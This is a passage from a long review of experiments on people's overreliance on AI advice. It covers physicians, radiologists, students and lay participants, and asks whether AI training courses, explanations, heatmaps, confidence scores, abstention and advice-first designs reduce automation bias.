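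People also have to remember the lessons while working. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, recommend short descriptions that people can act on and that cover only common or serious behaviours. Stringham and colleagues quantify a similar idea with two measures of a failure pattern. Coverage is the pattern's share of all the AI's errors, and error ratio is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones within the pattern. A pattern such as "hard problems" has high coverage but a low error ratio, so a person who avoided the AI on all such problems would lose many right answers.

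### When nobody reveals the right answer

The Berlin students could tell when they had accepted a wrong diagnosis, because the repair failed and the warning light stayed red. Someone who takes a chatbot's advice may never find out that it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied what difference this makes. Students answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer. All of the students had read a general warning that their advisor might not always be correct and that they should think critically.

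For some students, GPT-4.5 argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations. Those who saw the correct answer after each conversation became harder to persuade. When GPT-4.5 disagreed with them, it persuaded 56% in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. People who got no feedback did not learn to tell good advisors from bad. Across the experiments, consistently wrong assistants persuaded them 48% of the time and consistently right ones 38%.

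Even with feedback, the wrong assistant persuaded 61% of students in the fifth conversation, after four errors in a row. The researchers had chosen a question each student felt unsure about, and estimated that about 40% would have switched answers by chance. Students knew by then that the assistant was unreliable, rating it 5.6 on a seven-point scale of how often it said incorrect things, but the four failures hadn't taught them how to resist a persuasive argument on a question they found difficult.

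Physicians in another experiment learned little, even though they saw immediately after each decision whether the patient recovered. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 physicians to decide whether to treat each of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

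The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labeled "highly sensitive" and 56% of the others. In a group of 30, that difference means about ten more untreated patients and about five fewer recoveries because of a meaningless label. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct rating was 50 for both.

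The physicians' own choices made the error hard to discover. A typical physician left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show what happened without the drug. Recovery also depended partly on luck, so no single patient's outcome could prove the label wrong. In the Berlin simulation, by contrast, one failed repair was enough to reveal the aid's error.

In a second experiment, 118 physicians made an error that is harder to excuse. This time the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The average physician treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated, which should have been enough to rule out a large benefit. Yet they rated the drug at 67.6 for "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others, though the correct rating was zero. Perhaps some physicians reported how often treated patients recovered instead of how much the drug helped.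 That would explain a rating near 70, but not the lower rating for the other group, whose treated patients recovered just as often.

Vinas and colleagues point out that the physicians knew nothing else about the disease and probably assumed that someone had validated the AI system, so deferring to it was somewhat reasonable. The experiments show that experience with a faulty AI is not the same as failure exposure in training, where someone makes sure that the learner recognises the failure. Because nobody had warned the physicians that the AI might be wrong, the experiments do not show that outcome feedback fails after a warning or a proper lesson.

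*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) uses "feedback" to mean the AI's own output, a heatmap of the areas that influenced the AI followed by its diagnosis. The 94 participants, 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers, each judged three sets of X-rays of the arm or hand and never saw the right answers. The AI was right in only 12 of the 21 cases.

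When the AI was wrong, the students' accuracy fell from 59% to 49% and the qualified radiographers' from 69% to 64%, although falls of this size could be due to chance. Both groups' trust in the AI fell by 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 5. They had evidently noticed that something was wrong, but they had little chance to learn which diagnoses to reject, because they saw only three cases each and weren't given the right answers.

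### Hours, not months

None of these experiments shows whether the effects of practice last even a week. Bahner and colleagues trained and tested people with AFIRA in one session, and Mozannar and colleagues tested people straight after the lessons. In the experiment with 88 students, the longest sessions lasted about two hours. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that reliance normally develops over months and years. A mammogram reader who spends 30 seconds on each case gets through 20 cases in ten minutes, and so could see as many correct diagnoses in a morning as it took to restore the Berlin students' trust. Those students kept checking after their trust returned, but no one has followed them, or anyone like them, through months in which the aid is nearly always right. This is one reason for proposals to plant test cases in daily work.

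The participants also limit what we can conclude. The Berlin experiments tested young engineering students who had hours of training and saw readings that clearly contradicted the wrong diagnosis. Even among them, the share who followed a wrong diagnosis ranged from about one in eight to three in four across experiments, so the size of the benefit elsewhere is hard to predict. Stringham and colleagues recruited doctoral students in language technology and their friends, after online workers had mostly misunderstood the task or not taken it seriously. People in a compulsory workplace course might resemble either these recruits or the online workers.

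The AI may also change before people forget the lesson. Stringham and colleagues looked for types of school mathematics problem on which a model got at least a third of its answers wrong. They found five such types for GPT-3.5, covering 38% of its errors, but only one for the later GPT-4o, covering 11%. Even an up-to-date lesson would have left out the other 89% of GPT-4o's errors.

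## Has a course on AI been shown to protect doctors?

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what large language models can do, how to write prompts for them and how to evaluate their output critically.

In the summer of 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, or use their ordinary reference sources instead. A random half received ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which advice each participant had received graded the reasoning, including the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for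 and against each, and the proposed next steps.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups received good advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the other three was about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the top diagnosis. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, so the gap was probably even larger among the physicians who did.

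The trial compared the second group with physicians who received good advice, not with physicians working alone, so part of the gap comes from the second group not getting that help. Still, the trial is good evidence that 20 hours of training does not fully protect physicians from an AI system's mistakes.

The trial cannot show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken one. FindATrial's *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis* lists at least ten hours' instruction on ChatGPT or a similar model, with hands-on practice, as a condition of entry. These physicians lost 14 points to the errors, but the trial doesn't show how many points untrained physicians would have lost. If they would have lost 20, the course reduced the loss by six points. If they would have lost 14, it made no difference. If they would have lost only ten, perhaps because people who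 have never learned to write prompts consult ChatGPT less, the course did harm.

Some readers have taken the trial as proof that training fails. In the newsletter AI-Rx, Patel concludes, "This isn't an education problem. It's a neurobiology problem." Patel also attributes the 14-point reduction to AI exposure, although both groups had AI.

Two related trials also leave this question open, because all their physicians had trained in AI. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* was meant to test whether training improves reasoning when physicians can use a language model, but none of its 60 physicians was untrained. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi et al., 2026) randomised what its 72 physicians saw on the screen rather than what they had learned.

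### Experiments that randomised the teaching

To test whether teaching works, researchers must randomly assign who gets it and then observe what people do when the AI is wrong. The Berlin experiments did this with engineering students. Nobody appears to have published such a trial of a full AI course for doctors, and the closest studies tested students, very short lessons, or both.

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested a prominent one-line warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. In each of three cases, 186 medical students chose between two diagnoses, then read an explanation, supposedly from ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct. A random half of the students also saw the warning. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

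This is weaker evidence against warnings than the title suggests. The confidence interval is wide enough that the warning could have halved such changes or doubled them. The researchers had also written every case to fit both diagnoses, so changing one's mind was not clearly a mistake. The students also took so little notice of the advice that the warning had little overreliance to prevent.

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school with mathematics puzzles, which have one right answer. Puppart and Aru randomly gave each pupil either a general introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also explained how it works, its limits and how to use it wisely. The pupils then saw eight puzzle solutions from ChatGPT, four of them wrong, and accepted or rejected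 each one.

| | Introduction only | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong solution | 56% | 49% |
| Rejected a right solution | 19% | 37% |

The fall in overreliance could easily be due to chance, but the rise in underreliance was statistically significant. Rejecting a wrong solution also helped pupils little, because they then found the right answer in only 22 of 69 cases (32%), hardly better than guessing among the four remaining options. If that rate was the same in both groups, pupils who read the full text solved about 40% of the puzzles and the others about 47%.

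The true harm is probably smaller, because Puppart and Aru removed ChatGPT's answer from the options once a pupil had rejected it. Anyone who rejected a right answer was therefore certain to get the puzzle wrong. Outside the experiment, some of these pupils would have reached the right answer.

The text may also have taught the wrong things. Pupils spent an average of 4.3 minutes on it and afterwards felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly better informed about its limits. Puppart and Aru also cite earlier experiments with more encouraging results, including one by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance. A trial with 36 pupils can't overturn those results, but it suggests that a lesson can put people off good advice more than bad advice.

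A longer lesson with practice did better in a French school. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 pupils aged about 13 to 15 who had attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who had not. The workshop explained why chatbots make mistakes and had pupils predict whether a prompt would work, judge the answer and revise the prompt. Two days later, both groups solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information.

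Pupils who took the workshop accepted fewer of the poor prompts than the other pupils did (51.5% against 66.7%), and also fewer of the good ones (74.4% against 79.2%). Their d′, a measure of how well they told good prompts from poor ones, was about 0.6, against 0.4 for the others. The workshop may therefore have made pupils more discerning as well as more suspicious, though a difference this small could be chance. After accepting a poor prompt, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question about twice as often (59% against 28%). They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their final answers were modestly better.

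But the timetable, not chance, determined which classes attended. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, so those who took it may have been keener. The study also tested whether pupils noticed vague prompts and inadequate answers, which is easier than noticing that a confident, detailed answer is wrong.

Studies of AI teaching for medical students and doctors usually have no untaught group for comparison. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 medical students a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, then had them diagnose a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Students whose accuracy changed in either direction rated the chatbot as more influential than those whose accuracy stayed the same, so students seem to have noticed its influence without knowing whether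 it was good or bad. Because all the students were given the lecture, the results don't show whether the chatbot would have misled more or fewer of them without it.

*Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence* reports that general practitioners and internists scored higher on test cases when they used AI after a tailored course. The gain could have come from the course, the AI or both.

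Comparing people who already had training with people who had none is no more conclusive. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* found that nurses in a Romanian hospital were more likely to use an AI early-warning system correctly if they had prior training in the rules for AI. The link was no longer statistically significant after weighting to make the groups more alike.

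### Knowing medicine or knowing AI

In *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful*, Waldock, Lam and colleagues (2025) surveyed 148 final-year students at Imperial College London. They showed the students ten exam questions with answers from GPT-3.5, five of which were wrong, and asked whether each answer was correct. For the typical question, 61% of students judged correctly, or 56% after excluding those who gave vague or inaccurate reasons. These figures do not measure how often AI-trained students spot errors.

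The survey did not test an AI course, and the 56% covers both right and wrong answers. The median share of students who judged an answer correctly was 71% for the five wrong answers and 57% for the five right ones, so they were better at catching GPT-3.5's mistakes than at recognising its correct answers. They might be less suspicious at work, where nobody asks them to judge whether each answer is correct.

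Waldock and colleagues asked students which official teaching had helped most, and 72% of the comments named pathology or interactive teaching with cases and questions. This is only the students' opinion, and many skipped the question, but it makes sense that people need to know a subject before they can tell when a chatbot is wrong about it.

None of the clinicians studied in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had any formal education in AI. When diagnostic software made a wrong suggestion, those still in medical training never reached the right decision, while those who had finished did so two-thirds of the time. Each clinician used the software on only two cases, so these results rest on very few decisions. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* also describes medical students deferring to wrong AI advice noticeably more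 than experienced doctors did.

If knowledge of disease is what protects doctors, 20 hours of extra medical teaching might protect them more than 20 hours on AI. A fair trial of an AI course would therefore give the comparison group an equally long course on medicine.

### Recommending education anyway

Reviews and professional bodies recommend training with much more confidence than this evidence supports. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, call continuous professional education essential to the use of AI in breast imaging. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, also calls targeted training for clinicians essential. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiographers*, radiographers' societies have written that education and training must underpin the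 changes AI brings to their work. The American Association of Colleges of Osteopathic Medicine (AACOM) already offers a module, *Evaluating AI Output*, that teaches people to check an answer's relevance, accuracy, clarity and completeness.

Researchers often recommend training in studies that did not test it. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 medical students to receive misleading AI explanations, correct ones or none. Misleading explanations lowered accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it. EndoAI (2026) quotes the team as calling for a "strategic pivot towards building learners' critical appraisal skills", but the trial did not teach those skills. Leroy and colleagues likewise recommend pairing their software with AI literacy training "that mitigates automation bias",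 which assumes that such training is already available.

Those who recommend training also disagree about what it should cover. *Radiology Training Faces an AI Skills Shift* reports no consensus on which AI skills trainee radiologists need. The sepsis review makes unusually specific suggestions, including simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice. Such simulations are a form of failure exposure, which has better evidence behind it than lectures do, though that evidence doesn't come from studies of doctors.

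Teaching doctors about the tools they will use is reasonable, and a course may be worthwhile for other reasons. But a 20-hour course for 500 doctors takes 10,000 hours of their time, and a hospital that treats it as the main safeguard may neglect others. AHRQ, the American government's agency for research on healthcare quality, cautions that relying on clinicians as the final check assumes they will review AI output effectively and consistently, which they do not always do.

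### A trial that would settle it

A decisive trial would randomly assign doctors to take the course or not, and then randomly give them correct or faulty advice on the same cases. Comparing the four combinations would show how much faulty advice lowers doctors' scores with and without training. Researchers would also need to report the scores with correct advice, because a course can reduce that drop in two different ways, as these invented figures show.

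| | Score with correct advice | Score with faulty advice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No course | 85% | 65% | 20 points |
| Course that helps doctors spot errors | 85% | 71% | 14 points |
| Course that makes doctors doubt all advice | 81% | 67% | 14 points |

Both courses reduce measured automation bias by six points. But if the AI is wrong in one case in ten, doctors average 83.0% without a course, 83.6% after the first course and 79.6% after the second.

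The main obstacle is the number of doctors needed. Suppose that N doctors divide evenly among the four combinations and that their scores have a standard deviation of σ. To measure the average effect of training, researchers compare one half of the doctors with the other half, and the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is 2σ/√N. To measure whether training shrinks the loss, they compare the loss among trained doctors with the loss among untrained doctors, which statisticians call testing for an interaction. The interaction depends on four averages, each from a quarter of the doctors, so its standard error is 4σ/√N, twice as large. Halving a standard error takes four times as many people, so detecting an interaction takes about four times as many doctors as detecting an average effect of the same size.

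The Pakistani trial had 44 physicians, and its confidence interval implies a standard error of about 2.9 points. If scores varied as much in a new trial, it would need roughly 80 physicians to have an 80% chance of detecting a six-point average effect, and about 320 to have the same chance of detecting a six-point reduction in the loss. For a three-point reduction, it would need about 1,300. Researchers would need fewer if they gave every physician correct advice on some cases and faulty advice on others, because they could then measure each physician's loss directly.

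Untrained comparison groups are also hard to recruit. *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence* explains that adding one was impractical because few doctors would repeat long tests without getting a course in return. Researchers could promise the comparison group the same course later. If they tested both groups again after six months, just before the comparison group took the course, they would also learn whether any protection lasts.

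## Which changes to the display reduce overreliance?

A course has to change what people do weeks or months later, while a change to the display takes effect at the moment of decision and reaches everyone who uses the aid, trained or not. But a constant reminder like Skitka's "Verify" message does not help. To improve people's judgement of advice, a display has to look different when the advice is wrong or make the mistake easier to find. Otherwise it can only raise or lower how often they follow advice, whether it is right or wrong.

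### Showing where the AI looked

If a program shows what its answer is based on, a clinician should be able to notice when the basis is irrelevant. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to let clinicians review the logic of medical AI in this way, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether such review works. They gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants the records and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was a cause.

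The clinicians judged two cases alone and six with an AI model's ratings. Three of the six cases used deliberately biased models. One such model rated pneumonia as likely if the patient was 80 or older. A random half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of what had most influenced the rating. The age-biased model's heatmaps highlighted features such as low bone density, a sign of age, not pneumonia.

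| Change from unaided accuracy (73%) | Rating only | Rating and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Heatmaps recovered only about two of the 11 points lost to the biased models, and that gain could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even at the top of that range, clinicians would still have lost four points. Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that the patients did not have. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the faulty explanations to be obvious and was surprised that people relied on the ratings anyway.

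The heatmaps did no harm, though. If the figures in the table are exact, AI without heatmaps lowers average accuracy once more than about a fifth of its ratings are biased. With heatmaps, the threshold is about a third. Perhaps the effect was small because few hospital clinicians know how to read a heatmap, in which case radiologists might have done better.

Adding heatmaps to AI ratings apparently reduced overreliance in a Milan study. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times: alone, with AI ratings, and with both ratings and heatmaps. The researchers had shifted 30% of the ratings by one category. AuntMinnieEurope reports that when the rating appeared before the radiologists made their own decision, they followed 36.1% of the altered ratings without heatmaps and 17.8% with them. The rate fell most among the least experienced radiologists,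 from 41.7% to 20.0%.

This is the best result for any explanation discussed here, but there are several reasons to doubt its size. Everyone saw the heatmaps last, on mammograms they had already read twice, so they may have done better because they knew the cases or had become suspicious of the AI. The team's adjusted effect is also smaller than the raw one. An odds ratio of 0.56 would reduce 36% to about 24%, not 18%. Finally, the researchers altered only the ratings. If the heatmaps came from the unaltered program, they might have conflicted with the false ratings in a way that a truly mistaken program's heatmaps would not.

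Another study that added heatmaps last found that they barely improved accuracy. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans with an accuracy of 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI, and 88.5% with AI and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. These figures cover all cases, so the heatmap could still have helped on the few where the AI was wrong.

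The type of explanation can matter more when the AI is right than when it is wrong. RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* describes an experiment in which 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, read eight chest X-rays with a simulated AI assistant. The assistant explained its diagnosis either by drawing a box around the important area or by showing similar images from earlier cases. When the AI's diagnosis was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with similar images. When it was wrong, they were correct 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with similar images.

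Boxes therefore led to more correct diagnoses overall as long as the AI was right more than a quarter of the time. Physicians also decided faster with boxes, whether the AI was right or wrong. They always had an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether either type was better than a diagnosis alone. The original paper, *Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024), also reports that the type of explanation affected physicians who were not aware of it, so a hospital that chose a display by asking its doctors which one helped them could easily choose the wrong one.

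An accurate explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) found that explanations helped people when the explanation and the AI's answer were both right or both wrong. When the answer was wrong but the explanation was correct, the explanation misled people into agreeing with the AI. For instance, a box around a real abnormality could make a wrong diagnosis more convincing.

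### Written reasons

Language models can generate prose explanations of their answers, which people may find easier to follow than a heatmap. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested such explanations in *AI Knows Best?* with 47 trained tutors and 48 online workers, who judged whether a tutor had praised a pupil effectively. Each person worked without AI, with GPT-4's verdict alone, and with the verdict plus written reasoning, highlighted phrases or both. GPT-4's verdict was correct on 16 of the 20 items in each condition.

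On the items that GPT-4 got wrong, people working alone were wrong 53% of the time. Seeing GPT-4's verdict raised this to 71%, and seeing its written reasoning as well raised it to 77%. Highlighting did not significantly increase overreliance. The written reasoning also reduced underreliance, which roughly offset the added overreliance, so overall accuracy was no better than with the verdict alone.

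People spent 10 to 12 seconds on each item when they had reasoning to read, compared with 6 or 7 when they saw only the verdict, but they evidently did not use the extra time to find GPT-4's mistakes. They also remained less accurate than GPT-4 alone, mostly because the trained tutors often overruled it when it was right.

*LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that radiologists who saw GPT-4's advice with a step-by-step rationale made more accurate diagnoses than those who saw a single diagnosis or a list of five. The researchers left GPT-4's errors in the advice. The rationale might have helped radiologists spot those errors, since they could compare each step with the image. But if GPT-4 was usually right, the gain could also have come from radiologists following its advice more often.

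### More information, the same judgement

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, separated these two possibilities. They asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only its overall verdict. Others also saw its separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, a written explanation, or both.

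| Display | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| With explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| With both | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

The richest display produced the most correct decisions but also the fewest corrections of wrong advice. People who saw it were hardly better at telling good advice from bad than those who saw the plainest display (a signal detection d′ of about 0.38 versus 0.31). They were mainly more willing to follow advice of any quality, which raised their accuracy because GPT-5.1 was more accurate than they were. Someone who accepted every verdict without looking at the car would have scored 75%, higher than the average in each of the four groups.

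People took agreement between the two separate verdicts as proof that the advice was right, and ignored disagreement, which was supposed to warn them. When the verdicts agreed, showing them led people to follow right advice 80.0% of the time, up from 70.8%, but to override wrong advice only 25.0% of the time, down from 37.5%. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them changed neither figure by more than a percentage point.

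Agreement between the verdicts did not predict accuracy in this experiment, because Mishra and colleagues chose cars for which GPT-5.1 was right equally often whether or not its verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. In a real system, disagreement might well predict errors, and people might learn to use it if they got feedback, which these participants did not. Mishra and colleagues suggest testing a display that shows the separate verdicts only when they conflict, which would remove the false reassurance of seeing them agree.

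Visible disagreement can also make people too suspicious of the AI. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which a second opinion that contradicted the AI made people rely on it less, whether the AI was right or wrong. A poor course can produce the same general suspicion.

### The case for cheaper checks

Defenders of explanations can reply that most of these experiments tested the wrong kind. Fok and Weld, cited by Mishra and colleagues, argue that explanations help mainly when they let people verify the answer. The car explanations described how GPT-5.1 had reached its answer but added no evidence about the car. A heatmap shows a doctor which parts of an image influenced the model, but it doesn't make it easier to decide whether a shadow there is pneumonia.

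The argument is about costs. A sensible person checks an answer when

time the check takes < chance the answer is wrong × chance the check reveals it × time the error would cost

Suppose an AI is wrong one time in ten, a check reveals 80% of its errors, and each missed error leads to ten minutes of rework. A check then saves 48 seconds on average, so it is worth making if it takes 30 seconds but not if it takes two minutes. An explanation that shortens the check from two minutes to 30 seconds should therefore reduce overreliance. An explanation that only gives reasons to believe the answer doesn't make checking faster, and it may make the answer seem less likely to be wrong, so people check even less.

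*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that people check an AI system's sources more often when they can open them on the same screen. Its 208 participants saw claims of the kind that fact-checkers investigate, each with an AI system's verdict, and decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. They could open the two documents behind each verdict with one click, without leaving the screen. About two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In earlier studies, where sources were links to other websites, people clicked on them 10% to 28% of the time.

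Participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones. That gives a d′ of about 1.0, three times as high as in the used-car experiment. However, the tasks were too different for a fair comparison, and choosing to do more research is easier than committing to the opposite answer. Everyone had access to the documents, so we can't tell from this experiment how much they helped.

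The study gave some people a written justification of the verdict, others an account of why the system was more or less certain, and the rest neither. Neither explanation significantly changed how often people used wrong verdicts. But 83% of the people without an explanation opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that got one. An explanation can save people from reading the evidence, which is fine if it summarises the evidence accurately. Some participants spotted errors in the system's logic by reading its explanation, but someone who reads only the explanation will not discover what it left out.

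Evidence that is easy to consult helps only if people can judge it. Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources, and participants looked for other signs of quality. Some participants trusted documents more because they contained statistics.

### Confidence scores

An aid could also show how likely each answer is to be right. Unlike a general warning, this estimate varies from case to case.

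Marking uncertain cases can move some overreliance to the other cases instead of removing it. For example, an aid might make 100 errors in 1,000 cases and mark 200 cases as uncertain, including 60 of the errors. Someone who checks only those 200 will encounter an error in about one of every three checks, compared with one in ten if they checked everything. The other 40 errors are among the 800 cases that the aid marks as confident. If people check those cases less than they used to, they may miss more of the 40 errors.

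People do respond to such scores. In the fact-checking experiment, they used 63% of the verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty. But Warren and colleagues had balanced the cases so that high-certainty verdicts were right no more often than low-certainty ones. A hospital would need to check that an aid's confidence scores match its accuracy on the hospital's own patients before showing the scores to anyone.

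Everyone in that experiment saw a score, so it doesn't show whether scores are better than no scores. Warren and colleagues cite research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" reduced overreliance on a language model's answers. Their own longer explanations of uncertainty had less effect. People who read the explanations used 32% of the wrong verdicts, compared with 36% for people who got no explanation, and that difference could be due to chance. Some readers found the explanations contradictory and confusing.

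### An AI that declines to advise

An aid could withhold its advice when its confidence is low, so that people can't follow its wrong answers in those cases. Whether this improves joint performance depends on how well people do alone on those cases and how they treat the advice they still get.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied how people treat an AI's advice when the AI sometimes withholds it. Their 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, answering once before and once after seeing the AI's response. For some participants, the AI advised every time. Others were told that it would advise only when its input was likely to help, and on two of the middle decisions it displayed "No advice available". The researchers compared how often each group switched to the AI's recommendation in the last two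 decisions.

Among the 30% who rated their own financial skill highest, acceptance was 53.3% with the selective AI and 38.2% with the one that always advised. Among everyone else, the rates were 68.1% and 73.4% respectively, and the lower rate with the selective AI could be due to chance. The confident group also found the selective AI less tiring, which may be why they remained more open to it.

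This is evidence about underreliance only, because the AI never gave bad advice. Switching may not always have been an improvement either, since each question had two good options and the AI sometimes recommended one to people who had already chosen the other. Wolczynski and colleagues also chose at random when to withhold advice, whereas a real system would withhold it in cases that were difficult for it. If confident users become more willing to accept the advice that is still shown, any errors in it could do more damage.

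Withholding uncertain advice is harder with an aid that searches for problems. CAD leaves a film unmarked when it finds nothing, and readers already take the lack of marks as a sign of health. If an unmarked film could also mean that the software's result was uncertain, it would reassure readers when they should look harder. Such an aid would need to display a message that it had not assessed the image.

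### Making people answer first

Designers can delay the AI's advice instead of changing it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested what they call cognitive forcing, which includes making people wait for the AI's answer or give their own before seeing it. According to Mishra and colleagues, forcing reduces overreliance but requires more effort. People also like such designs less, and a hospital or office may switch off a feature that its staff resent.

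Forcing interrupts the habit of accepting the AI's answer without thinking. It gives people no new information about whether that answer is right, so it should help most when they could have found the mistake with a little thought. It can also make them defend their own answer and lose some of the benefit of good advice.

In the Milan mammography study, half of the altered ratings appeared only after the radiologist had made a decision. Deciding first apparently gave little protection. Without heatmaps, radiologists followed 36.1% of the altered ratings they saw before deciding, and they changed a correct decision in 33.9% of the cases where they saw the rating afterward. The second figure may understate the problem, because it is a share of all those cases, including ones where the first decision was already wrong. If radiologists were initially right in 86% of these cases, as they were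 in cases with unaltered ratings, they changed about 39% of their correct decisions.

A forced wait is no guarantee either. Everyone in the used-car experiment had to look at each listing for at least 20 seconds, and they still accepted more than half of the wrong advice. They might have accepted even more without the wait, since no group was free to hurry. (Whether reading the images first works as a clinical routine is a question about workflow.)

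### Marks only on request

Ordinary CAD shows all its marks at once. Dutch researchers built a version that shows marks only where the reader clicks on a suspicious spot. If the software has also found something there, it outlines the area and gives a score for how likely that area is to be cancer.

This design gives up CAD's original purpose of pointing out tumours that readers had overlooked. The researchers reasoned that readers often see a tumour but misjudge it, so they need more help with interpretation than with search. The design also removes one source of false reassurance, because every film starts without marks and their absence no longer suggests that the woman is healthy. A reader who clicks on a faint shadow and gets no response may still be wrongly reassured about that spot.

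In *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*, four screening radiologists and five non-radiologists trained to read mammograms judged 120 cases with and without this system. Forty of the cases had cancers that the original screening had missed. The researchers measured average sensitivity at the settings where readers would wrongly recall fewer than 10% of healthy women.

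| | Without CAD | With CAD on request |
|---|---|---|
| Non-radiologists | 25.2% | 39.2% |
| Radiologists | 24.9% | 29.3% |
| All readers | 25.1% | 34.8% |

Most of the gain came from the non-radiologists, and one of the four radiologists did worse with CAD. Reading time hardly changed. On average, readers never clicked on half of the software's 546 false findings, so those could not distract them. But they also missed a few of its correct findings, about five of 41, which they neither clicked on nor reported themselves.

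The researchers also calculated the results of having a computer average each reader's suspicion score with the software's. For the radiologists, this gave 32.7%, better than the 29.3% they reached when they saw the software's findings and decided for themselves. With only four radiologists, this is only weak evidence that they gave the software too little weight.

*Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography* (Hupse, Samulski and colleagues, 2013) compared CAD on request with ordinary prompts. Nine radiologists and three residents read 200 cases both ways. On a combined measure of sensitivity and false alarms, where higher is better, they scored 0.57 without CAD and 0.62 with CAD on request. Ordinary prompts did not change the score. CAD on request also gave suspicion scores, which may account for some of its advantage.

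Both studies compared joint performance with unaided reading, which most studies of explanations do not do. But neither gives separate results for the cancers that the software missed. The first study included only seven of these, so the readers could have done worse on all of them and still improved overall.

### Boxes and permanent records

A 2023 experiment with chest X-rays tested two small details of presentation. Five radiologists read the same 90 images four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a CT scan. Half the patients had lung cancer. After a first round without AI, the radiologists saw a label on each image, "Normal" or "Abnormal", supposedly from an AI program. The researchers had written the labels themselves and made 12 of them wrong.

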